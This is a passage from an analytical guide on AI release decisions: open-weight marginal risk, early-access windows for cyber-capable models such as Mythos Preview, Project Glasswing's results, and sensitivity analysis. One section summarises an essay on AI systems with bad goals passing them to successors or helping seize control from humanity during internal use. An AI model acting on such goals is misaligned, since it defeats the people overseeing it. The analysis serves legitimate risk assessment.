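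The model card also shows how much the answer depended on the date. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a DeepSeek model, and the outside testing group SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer stood out. The marginal risk had fallen because other companies released their models first, even though gpt-oss was as useful to a bioterrorist as before.

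Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of comparison as a "moving target", made without external oversight. OpenAI did ask outsiders to review its methods, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, but its own Safety Advisory Group judged the results. Most developers do less. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the testing standards they propose, while most met none.

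Greenblatt agreed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at biology, but he thought the tests left open whether models at this level were dangerous in absolute terms, which is the more important question if developers are to avoid a race to the bottom. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release being a clear step up. If each release raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the best model already public, eight releases would more than double it.

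### The scope can settle the answer in advance

Let L be the value of a release's effect on later AI risks, positive if it makes them smaller. The full comparison is

net value = B − H + L

The table shows what happens when an analyst keeps different parts of it or changes the baseline.

| What the analyst counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only deaths from biological attacks | No open model this capable | Withhold, however small the harm |
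| Those deaths and ordinary benefits | No open model this capable | Withhold, unless open weights add 0.1% to 1% to GDP |
| Those deaths and later AI risks | No open model this capable | Publish, if open weights cut later risks by more than 1 part in 16,000 |
| Benefits, and harm beyond what existing open models allow | Equally capable open models | Publish, however small the benefit |

In the first row, B and L are missing, so any harm above zero makes the net value negative. In the last row, H is close to zero, so any benefit makes the net value positive. An analyst could refine the estimated chance of a pandemic without changing either result. Two teams could also agree on every probability but give opposite advice because only one had counted later risks.

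A company can easily get the answer it wants by choosing a convenient scope and baseline, without changing any estimates. Developers can partly address this by fixing both before anyone knows the test results and publishing the answer under more than one choice of scope and baseline. The scope should also be the same for harms and benefits. A developer that credits its release with helping safety research years from now also has to count the harm it might do years from now.

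### Weights cannot be recalled

A developer that discovers a danger in a model on its own servers can add a filter, ban users or switch the model off. It can't do any of this once the weights are published. New safeguards in a later version don't help either, because attackers can keep using the old one. Attackers also don't need great skill to remove the model's original safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes tests in which her team found removing them "pretty trivial and low-cost".

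An estimate of harm per year does not show the difference between open-weight and API release, because both may do equal harm in the first months. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. If it is, it does $10 billion of harm a year, whether people download it or use it through an API. Otherwise it does none. The benefit is $700 million a year with open weights and $500 million through the API, and the model stays in use for four years. If the model is dangerous, the developer finds out after three months.

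| Choice | Expected benefit over four years | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| API, kept running whatever happens | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| API, shut down if dangerous | $1.8 billion | $0.25 billion | +$1.6 billion |
| API for three months, then open weights if safe | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion | +$2.2 billion |

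Because the developer can shut down the API, it ranks well above open weights. An analyst who left out that option would rank open weights higher. Waiting three months before publishing the weights does better than either, but that advantage depends on the developer learning something in that time. Fraud might show up that quickly, but a biological attack could take years to prepare, so the developer would learn little about that risk from three months without an incident.

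Irreversibility also matters less if someone else is about to publish an equally dangerous model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If a competitor in the example would publish an equivalent model after six months, the developer's open release adds only half a year of harm ($500 million in expectation) and half a year of benefit ($350 million). The net loss shrinks from $1.2 billion to $150 million.

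Some people think society can afford to wait and see. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after them. He says AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough for governments to ban open weights. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. But he thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking alone will get governments' attention.

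His argument works best for hacking, where small incidents happen every day. It also depends on the models already released when a ban begins being fairly harmless. The ban would stop new releases, but attackers would keep the models they had already downloaded and could improve them with further training.

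## How to decide who gets access first and for how long

Under staged access, a developer gives some people a new model earlier than others, so it has to choose who goes first and how long the rest wait. In the earlier example of open weights, waiting three months was worthwhile because the developer might discover that its model was dangerous. With a model that is good at hacking, waiting can also be worthwhile because defenders can use the time to repair their software.

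The software industry already gives defenders a head start on individual flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker in private and publishes it 90 days later. Landolt and colleagues argue that this head start is shrinking, because attackers with capable AI can find the same flaw themselves. They propose giving defenders early access to the AI model instead, and calculate how long that access should last before wider release.

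### A race between a patch and an attack

The calculation treats the release as a game in which the developer moves first by committing to a window of W weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately, while attackers have to use the previous one until the window closes and the new model becomes public. If W is zero, everyone gets the new model at the same time. The developer can also withhold the new model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

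A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find each flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a working attack on it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. Each week each side tries one step, and its AI model determines the chance that the step succeeds. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, doing one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch and less as more people do.

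For each possible window, a computer works out how the race would go if both sides played as well as possible. The developer picks the option with the highest payoff:

U = u − c × ℓ

The defender's welfare, u, is the negative of the expected damage, minus a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The loss from each week of delay is c, and ℓ is the number of weeks the developer withholds the model from attackers.

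### Equal access can favour the attacker

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance per week of building an exploit, so an attack takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks on average to prepare. A defender with the same model needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The table also shows the results when one side has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, using their estimates for that model.

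| Who has Mythos Preview | Average weeks until an attack is ready | Average weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only defenders | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When everyone has the new model, both sides get faster, but the attacker's average lead grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. When only defenders have it, the patch usually comes first. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it, and AI doesn't shorten that time in this game.

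In the full game, Landolt and colleagues gave both sides the same model and upgraded it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 (apparently attacks per week), while the defender's welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

They attribute this to the defender having more steps to complete, but the estimated rates matter too. With GPT-4o's rates, a patch would ship after about 35 weeks on average and an attack would be ready after 39, so the defender would be slightly ahead despite the extra steps. The attacker is ahead only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, because the estimated chance of building an exploit rises faster than the chances of writing and testing a patch. Someone who thought AI was speeding up testing as much as exploit-building would see less reason to hold a model back.

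### Where the numbers come from

The nine weeks of installation come from a security company's figure for the average time software firms take to fix a flaw, which is 63 days. The weekly chances come from a simulated Delphi panel of five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all run on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues gave the panel the results of hacking and programming tests and asked it to convert them into a weekly chance of success for each step. They chose GPT-5.1 so that no model would rate itself. But the spread between the personas' answers probably understates the uncertainty, as with any panel run on one LLM.

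There was no public data on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values on an invented pair of models. They found the band in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game, and set the cost, c, at 0.05, inside that band. Because this choice favoured an intermediate window, a developer can't treat that result as an independent finding. The researchers later varied the cost for Mythos Preview itself, and some period of early access stayed optimal across the range they examined, so the case for having a window is stronger than the case for any particular length.

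### Twelve weeks or twenty-four

When an attacker and a defender compete over two flaws, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units. If early access never ended, welfare would rise by 3.75 units, so the 24-week window provides most of the benefit. Subtracting 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 units in total, leaves a net gain of 2.28 units.

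The 24-week window is better than immediate release only if delay costs less than 3.48 / 24 = 0.145 a week. If a fully exposed flaw does $100 million of damage a week, the window saves $348 million, and the assumed cost of delay is $5 million a week. In the earlier benefit example, a new model was worth $1 billion a year to its users, or about $19 million a week. At that rate, a 24-week delay would cost about $460 million, more than the window saves, although a shorter window might still be worthwhile.

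Landolt and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation of four successive releases, using one flaw and 150 random draws of the panel's rates for each release. Giving defenders early access was the best option in 80% to 95% of draws. For Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% of draws. The median early-access window for that release was 12 weeks, and 80% of draws gave windows between 9 and 15 weeks.

The 95% reflects only uncertainty about the rates, because every draw used the same cost of delay, installation speed and rules. It is not the chance that early access is the right policy. Adding a second flaw moves the best window from 12 weeks to 24, far outside the 9-to-15 range, so this one change to the model's structure mattered more than all the uncertainty about the rates. Real defenders face thousands of flaws. Landolt and colleagues stop at three because the number of situations to compute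 grows exponentially with the number of flaws, and two points are too few to extrapolate to thousands.

They also used the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from many starting points, to see which rates matter most. The defender's chances of testing and writing a patch had the largest effects on welfare and on the attacker's success. A developer that helps defenders test patches faster might therefore do as much good as one that makes everyone else wait longer.

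The attacker's ability to work backwards from a patch mattered least, although the panel's figure for it looks too low. A 29% chance per week implies that attackers need about three and a half weeks on average to turn a patch into an attack, even with Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one criminal operation in which AI agents turn a new patch into a working attack without human involvement. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attackers exploiting five flaws in medical-records software within a day after the flaws received their public catalogue numbers. If attackers can do this with models they already have, withholding the newest one does little to protect users who are slow to install patches.

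The game also assumes that attackers stay one model behind until the window closes. A rival can end the head start early by releasing an equally capable model. The best open models are only four to seven months behind in cyber capability, so a window of 24 weeks, or about five and a half months, could outlast the head start.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried staged access with Mythos Preview, the model in the calculation. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced on 7 April that it would give the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, but did not set how many weeks the restricted access would last. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, and said that it would need better safeguards before it could release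 models of this class widely.

In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, nine weeks after the first announcement, it began rolling out a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). But Fable 5 passes questions about hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

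So the public waited nine weeks for most of what the model can do, while access to its hacking capabilities stayed restricted. The game doesn't include the option of releasing a filtered version first, and adding it could change the answer a lot. If the filtered version gives the public nine-tenths of the value, the loss from delay falls from 0.05 to 0.005 a week, and a developer can justify restricting the remaining tenth for much longer. The weak point is the filter. Anterola and colleagues guessed that filters on a public API leave roughly half the harm in place.

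In August Anthropic found another way to offer the benefit while limiting the danger. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the successor model in the background and show the customer only the result, such as a suggested patch. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. Since October, vetted professionals have also been able to apply for one of three tiers of direct access, with stricter checks for riskier work.

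In an early result, Mozilla announced that its Firefox 150 browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. That is a twelvefold rise, whereas the GPT-5.1 panel estimated that the weekly chance of finding a flaw would rise only from 22% to 31%. The two measures differ, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the panel could have underestimated the jump.

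Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it could fix its own code directly. Many open-source projects, by contrast, depend on volunteers. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects and that 75 had been patched. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies using a security tool based on the publicly available Opus 4.7 had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. This suggests giving access first to organisations that can fix what they find, and sending volunteers help with patches along with the reports.

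### What has happened since

Counts of what Glasswing has achieved differ enormously. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November the record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, 15 of them added since early September. Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches and says that the partners' data came from only 33 organisations. People outside those organisations cannot easily check the data.

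Even the larger figures show far more flaws found than fixed, partly because someone has to confirm that a flaw is real before a volunteer can patch it. The game leaves out this step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not vulnerabilities. If checking took five weeks on average, the patch in the earlier table would ship after about 15 weeks even with early access, and an attacker using the older model would be ready first.

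The number of findings is also a poor measure of how much damage the fixes prevent. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview overstated the severity in 13 of the 27 cases that outsiders had also rated. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. Most flaws go unexploited anyway. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that of about 95,000 flaws catalogued this year, only around 200 had reached the US government's list of those being actively exploited.

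There are clearer signs that secrecy doesn't last. Duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that other people find the same flaws while reports wait in the queue, though some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans. The team behind OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers, has seen several cases of a second researcher independently finding a flaw that AI had already identified. It now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

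Patching in a hurry can also do damage, although in the game a tested patch never breaks anything. In November, an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency failed while staff were patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy use of AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) describes this failure as the only one of several recent outages that officials have publicly tied to AI.

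None of this shows whether the window was the right length. To measure the window's effect, someone would need to know how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### The case against waiting

AI Futures Notes' summer 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that waiting can worsen a different danger, that of AI systems taking control from humanity or helping a small group do so. Delaying a public release doesn't prevent this, because a company can use a new model on its own research, including to help build its successor, before anyone outside has access. If the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on, and the damage may already be done by the time the company considers a public release.

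The essay argues that delay also leaves the public further behind. Delay postpones the two benefits Greenblatt saw in open weights, public awareness and outside safety research, and it leaves a few people inside the company with abilities that nobody else has. Access for selected partners, as in Glasswing, provides little of either benefit. The essay tentatively recommends that a company not delay public release unless it also slows development and its own use of the model.

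The author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term and that its effect over one to five years is unclear. Public release also lets competitors use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author thinks may be the biggest drawback of release. The author still thinks that Mythos Preview posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

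If this argument is right, the payoff formula should count more harm from delay, and that harm may grow faster than the length of the window. Suppose each week of delay does harm equal to k times the number of weeks the public is already behind. A window of W weeks then does about kW²/2 of harm, so a 24-week window does four times as much harm as a 12-week one, instead of twice as much. To overturn the 24-week result, the added harm would have to exceed the net gain of 2.28 units, and nobody seems to have estimated it. As with open weights, the answer could depend on a long-term effect that the cyber calculation leaves out.

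A filtered public release partly addresses the objection because people can see most of what the new model does, but it doesn't address the company's own use of the model. According to the essay, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February, six weeks before it announced Glasswing. The author would prefer companies to release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research.

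## How to run a sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means varying inputs or assumptions to see which of them change the result or the decision. In the game about early access, for example, adding a second software flaw raised the best waiting time from 12 weeks to 24. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which only measures how wide the range of possible results is. An uncertainty analysis might show that expected harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, and a sensitivity analysis might then show that most of that range comes from not knowing how many criminals would use the AI model.

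Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 cybercrime estimate is a useful example because they listed their inputs and tried some variations themselves. They estimated that an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year through a public API and $0.32 billion through trusted access. They compared both figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. A sensitivity analysis can test whether public access still exceeds the benchmark, and trusted access still stays below it, when the inputs change.

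### One input at a time

The easiest method is to set one input at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values, keep the others at their central values, and record the results. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado plot, a bar chart with the most influential input at the top.

| Input | Range tried | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline harm from all cybercrime | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
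| Share of the added low-skill crime that AI-assisted defences cancel | 100% to 0% | $18.25 billion to $67.9 billion |
| Success rate of the added attacks on large firms | 8.4% to 88% | $52 billion to $76 billion |

The baseline has the largest effect because every other figure in the calculation is a proportion of it. Its range is the 90% confidence interval around the central figure of $500 billion. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, about $100 billion of that is spending on defence. Excluding this spending would lower the estimated added harm from $67.9 billion to $54.3 billion.

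To account for defence, Anterola and colleagues assumed that it offsets 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from the two least skilled tiers of attacker. The total added harm was then $67.9 billion, $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. A 100% offset leaves $18.25 billion, nearly all of it from skilled criminals attacking large firms.

The lower success rate of 8.4% comes from multiplying stage probabilities. The upper rate reflects the uncertainty from running only ten tests, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%.

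All of these results are far above the $1 billion benchmark. The results for trusted access stay below it when the baseline varies, ranging from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion. But the top of that range is within a factor of two of the benchmark and depends on unsourced exposure scalars.

### Break-even values

When nobody knows a plausible range for an input, an analyst can calculate the value at which the decision would change, and ask which side of it the truth is likely to be on. For exposure, the calculation is

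highest acceptable exposure = $1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5% of public access

A stricter benchmark of $500 million would lower this to 0.74%. With the $1 billion benchmark, the figure ranges from 7.4% at the lowest baseline to 0.74% at the highest.

The guesses for trusted access imply an overall exposure of about 0.47%. Trusted access would fail if it let through about 3.2 times as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assumed, or only 1.6 times as much at the highest baseline. They put the exposure of skilled criminals, who cause about half of the remaining harm, at 0.9%. If the other guesses are right, the total reaches $1 billion when this exposure is 4.7%, or 1.9% at the highest baseline. At that baseline, the verdict depends on whether identity checks and monitoring remove 99% of the exposure or 98%. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements that could settle this, so their second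 conclusion does not survive the sensitivity analysis. They treat the trusted-access figure as a target for auditors.

The test of defences stops at an offset of 100%, where defenders cancel all the added low-skill crime, but defenders could also use the AI model against crime that would have happened anyway. The $67.9 billion of added harm is 13.6% of the $500 billion baseline, so a release would reduce harm overall if it helped defenders prevent more than about 14% of existing cybercrime losses. This break-even value is the same for any baseline, because the added harm scales with the baseline. The surviving conclusion therefore covers only the harm attackers would add, and public access could still increase or reduce harm overall.

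### Monte Carlo simulation and rare disasters

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together, so an analyst can estimate how likely the harm is to exceed a benchmark. The July figures are point estimates, so they don't include that probability.

A simulation also gives the mean, which can be far from a typical result. Barrett, Murray and colleagues ran the human panel on ransomware attacks against smaller firms. They found that the expected harm, which is the mean of the simulated totals, was higher than at least three-quarters of those totals.

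Multiplying several uncertain quantities tends to produce this lopsided shape. If the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

When the 90% range of a lognormal harm estimate spans a factor of 10, σ is about 0.7 and the mean is 1.3 times the median. When the range spans a factor of 1,000, σ is about 2.1 and the mean is nine times the median. The worst 1% of draws then account for about two-fifths of the mean, so experts who agree closely about the other 99% might still disagree about the expected harm.

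A simulation can also miss a rare disaster. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a cost of $1 trillion adds $100 million a year to expected harm, but an analyst who runs 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of never drawing it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme outcomes separately.

Worms, which are malicious programs that spread themselves, are not among the ten kinds of attack in the July model and are a good candidate for separate treatment. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write the rare kind of exploit that spreads without anyone clicking on anything, the extra damage from data-destroying worms would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Past losses may also be a poor guide to the extremes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund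 report, which found that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

A simulation that draws each input separately assumes that the inputs are unrelated. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an analyst thinks the chance of passing each one is either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. If the five uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But all five might depend on one unknown, such as how much the AI model really helps. Then either every stage is at 20% or every stage is at 80%, and the average is

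(0.2⁵ + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 16.4%

The expected harm is more than five times as high, although the analyst's view of each stage hasn't changed. Multiplying conditional probabilities along an attack chain doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from uncertainty about those probabilities.

One remedy is to include the shared cause in the calculation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The AI model's ability could be one variable, with arrows to the quality of phishing emails and to the number of attacks a gang can run at once. An analyst can change the ability and see the combined effect on the total. She can also assume that harm has crossed a threshold and calculate which causes have become more likely.

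Jackson and colleagues warn that people who maintain such a network have to keep reviewing its arrows as well as its numbers. They also warn that treating each step as either a success or a failure, as is usual, leaves out partial successes.

### Global methods

Varying inputs one at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Saltelli and colleagues represent three uncertain inputs as the sides of a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches a corner, where all three are extreme together. With ten inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, about a third varied inputs one at a time, though fewer than one in ten used a model clearly simple enough for that method to be adequate.

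Global methods vary several inputs at the same time. The simplest method tries every combination of a few values for each input. The table does this for public access, using two values of each input from the tornado plot.

| Added low-skill crime cancelled by defences | Success rate against large firms | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm, $100 billion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion |
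| None | 8.4% | $52.4 billion | $10.5 billion |
| All | 60% | $18.25 billion | $3.65 billion |
| All | 8.4% | $2.8 billion | $0.55 billion |

One of the eight combinations is below $1 billion. An analyst who changed only one or two inputs at a time would not have found it. This outcome is very unlikely, because even with the low baseline and the low success rate, defences would have to cancel more than 95% of the added low-skill crime. It is therefore more accurate to say that public access almost certainly exceeds the benchmark than that it always does.

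Variance-based methods measure how much of the spread in the results each input causes. If the eight combinations are equally likely, defences account for 40% of the variance, the baseline for 36%, the success rate for 4%, and interactions between the inputs for the remaining 20%. An analyst who used these percentages to simplify the model might fix the success rate at 60% and miss the combination that changes the answer. If a decision depends on a benchmark, she should also check which inputs can push the result across it.

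Global methods are good at exposing mistakes, too. Saltelli and colleagues say that analysts rarely run one without finding an error in their model.

### Alternative structures

Varying the inputs can't reveal that the calculation has the wrong structure. The two success rates against large firms come from different structures, a simulated attack (60%) and a chain of stage probabilities (8.4%). When Anterola and colleagues varied the two stages of the chain that seemed hardest for AI, the result moved only between about 5% and 12%. An analyst who had used only the chain could have reported that range with some confidence, even though it is far below the 60% from the simulated attack.

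Other structural choices matter as much. The July model's total would more than double if it also counted the greater success of criminals who were already active.

Anterola and colleagues also fitted the split of baseline harm between kinds of attacker to the $500 billion total, so the dominance of low-skill crime is an assumption. Moving half of the two lowest tiers' baseline harm to the skilled tier would reduce the added harm only from $67.9 billion to about $59 billion. The added harm would fall below $1 billion only if almost all of the baseline harm came from state-level attackers, which is hard to believe. The conclusion about public access therefore depends little on this split.

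### Was the test severe?

A conclusion can survive a sensitivity analysis because it is well supported or because the tests were easy. A severe test is one that the conclusion would probably have failed if it were false.

Varying the baseline was an easy test because no credible value could have overturned the conclusion. With everything else fixed, added harm falls below $1 billion only if the baseline is under $7.4 billion a year, which is less than half of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

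A harder test would vary the number of extra attempts. Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI adds 2% to 20% more attempts, depending on the kind of attack, but didn't publish a range for these figures. Added harm is proportional to them, so the total would fall to $1 billion only if they were all about 68 times too high. For account takeover through phishing, that would mean 0.3% more attempts instead of 20%. It seems unlikely that a very capable AI model would add so little, but that is a judgement, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

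The benchmark is also very low compared with the baseline. On the central figure in the updated *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), AI would have to increase cybercrime by 0.2% to cause $1 billion of extra damage and by 2% to cause $10 billion. No survey could detect a 0.2% rise in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten. Almost any AI model that is useful to criminals would exceed the benchmark, and in the July calculation even a model that never completes the simulated attack exceeds it easily. The conclusion about public access is therefore probably right, but it does little to help a developer tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

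### What more information is worth

Some uncertainties are worth resolving before a decision and others aren't. The value of information is how much better the decision would be, in expectation, if the developer knew the answer first:

value of information = expected result of deciding after learning − expected result of the best decision now

Suppose a release would bring a benefit of $8 billion. There is a 20% chance that it would do $50 billion of harm and an 80% chance that it would do $1 billion. Releasing now has an expected value of

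8 − (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1) = −$2.8 billion

Withholding is worth zero, which is more than the expected value of releasing, so the developer should withhold. If it could first learn whether release would be harmless, it would release only in that case, and would have an 80% chance of gaining $7 billion. The expected value is then 0.8 × 7 = $5.6 billion. Since the best decision without the information is worth zero, the information is worth $5.6 billion. The developer should pay at most that much for it, including the costs of research and delay.

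Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous AI model 90% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless one 10% of the time. If the developer releases only after a clear result, the expected value is

0.8 × 0.9 × 7 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 42 = $4.2 billion

If the test catches only half of dangerous models, its value falls to $0.84 billion. If it catches fewer than 40%, it is worth nothing, because the developer would do better to withhold the model even when the test finds no danger.

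Information has no value if every possible answer leads to the same decision. The cybercrime baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten, but a developer that had to keep added harm below $1 billion would reject public access at either end of that range, so narrowing it wouldn't affect the choice. An audit of how many criminals get past trusted access could change the decision, so it is probably worth much more, even though the dollar amounts are smaller. Murray and colleagues suggest using the value of information to choose which experiments to run, and suspect that the number of attackers and the damage per attack will often deserve attention before the probabilities.

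### When no distribution is credible

The last example needed a probability for the harmful case, but for some risks any such number would be invented. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for long-term policy problems. In this method, analysts start with the available options and test each one against a wide range of possible futures, without first estimating how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which an option does badly, then try to redesign it or find another that does tolerably well across most of the range.

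They often measure an option's performance by its regret, which is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same future. The table adds trusted access to the previous example, with invented figures in billions of dollars.

| Option | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous, access checks work | Model is dangerous, access checks fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | 7 | −42 | −42 | 44 |
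| Trusted access | 3 | 2 | −5 | 5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Trusted access has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is the best option in only one of the three futures. It fails when the AI model is dangerous and the access checks don't work, so the developer would next strengthen the checks or plan a quick shutdown.

The analysis can reintroduce probabilities at the end as break-even values. Withholding beats trusted access only if the probability of the third future reaches a threshold between 29% and 38%, depending on how likely the other two are. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is below 29%.

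The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose which futures go in the table. They can add a catastrophe to argue against release or a miracle cure to argue for it. Looking only at the largest regret also gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

- A range for every important input, with a reason for both ends. Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts may narrow their ranges when an honest result would be inconveniently wide.
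- The break-even value of each input that could change the decision, and any measurement that would show which side of it the truth is on.
- The mean as well as the median, and how far the mean falls without the worst 1% of draws.
- Results with several inputs at their extremes together, and with shared causes linked.
- At least one calculation with a different structure, preferably by someone who didn't build the first.
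- An example of a plausible finding that would have reversed the conclusion.
- A check against later events. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the model only what people knew before a real incident, and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident.

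## How to turn the estimates into a release decision

A developer that knows how far to trust its estimates still needs a rule for choosing between release options, and sensible rules can lead to different choices. The table gives an invented example in billions of dollars a year. Either option causes a little harm in most years, but a rare disaster would add another $500 billion.

| | Public access | Trusted access |
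|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20 | 8 |
| Harm in an ordinary year | 2 | 1 |
| Harm in a year with a disaster | 502 | 501 |
| Chance of a disaster each year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | 12 | 1.5 |
| Net value | 8 | 6.5 |

### Four decision rules

A developer that wants the highest expected net value chooses public access, because 8 is more than 6.5. If it caps expected harm at 5, or accepts at most a 1% chance of losing more than 100 in a year, it has to reject public access but can still offer trusted access.

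The other common rule is to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An organisation has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace the rule to a 1974 British safety law and find it in nuclear, aerospace and shipping regulations. Regulators usually combine it with an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

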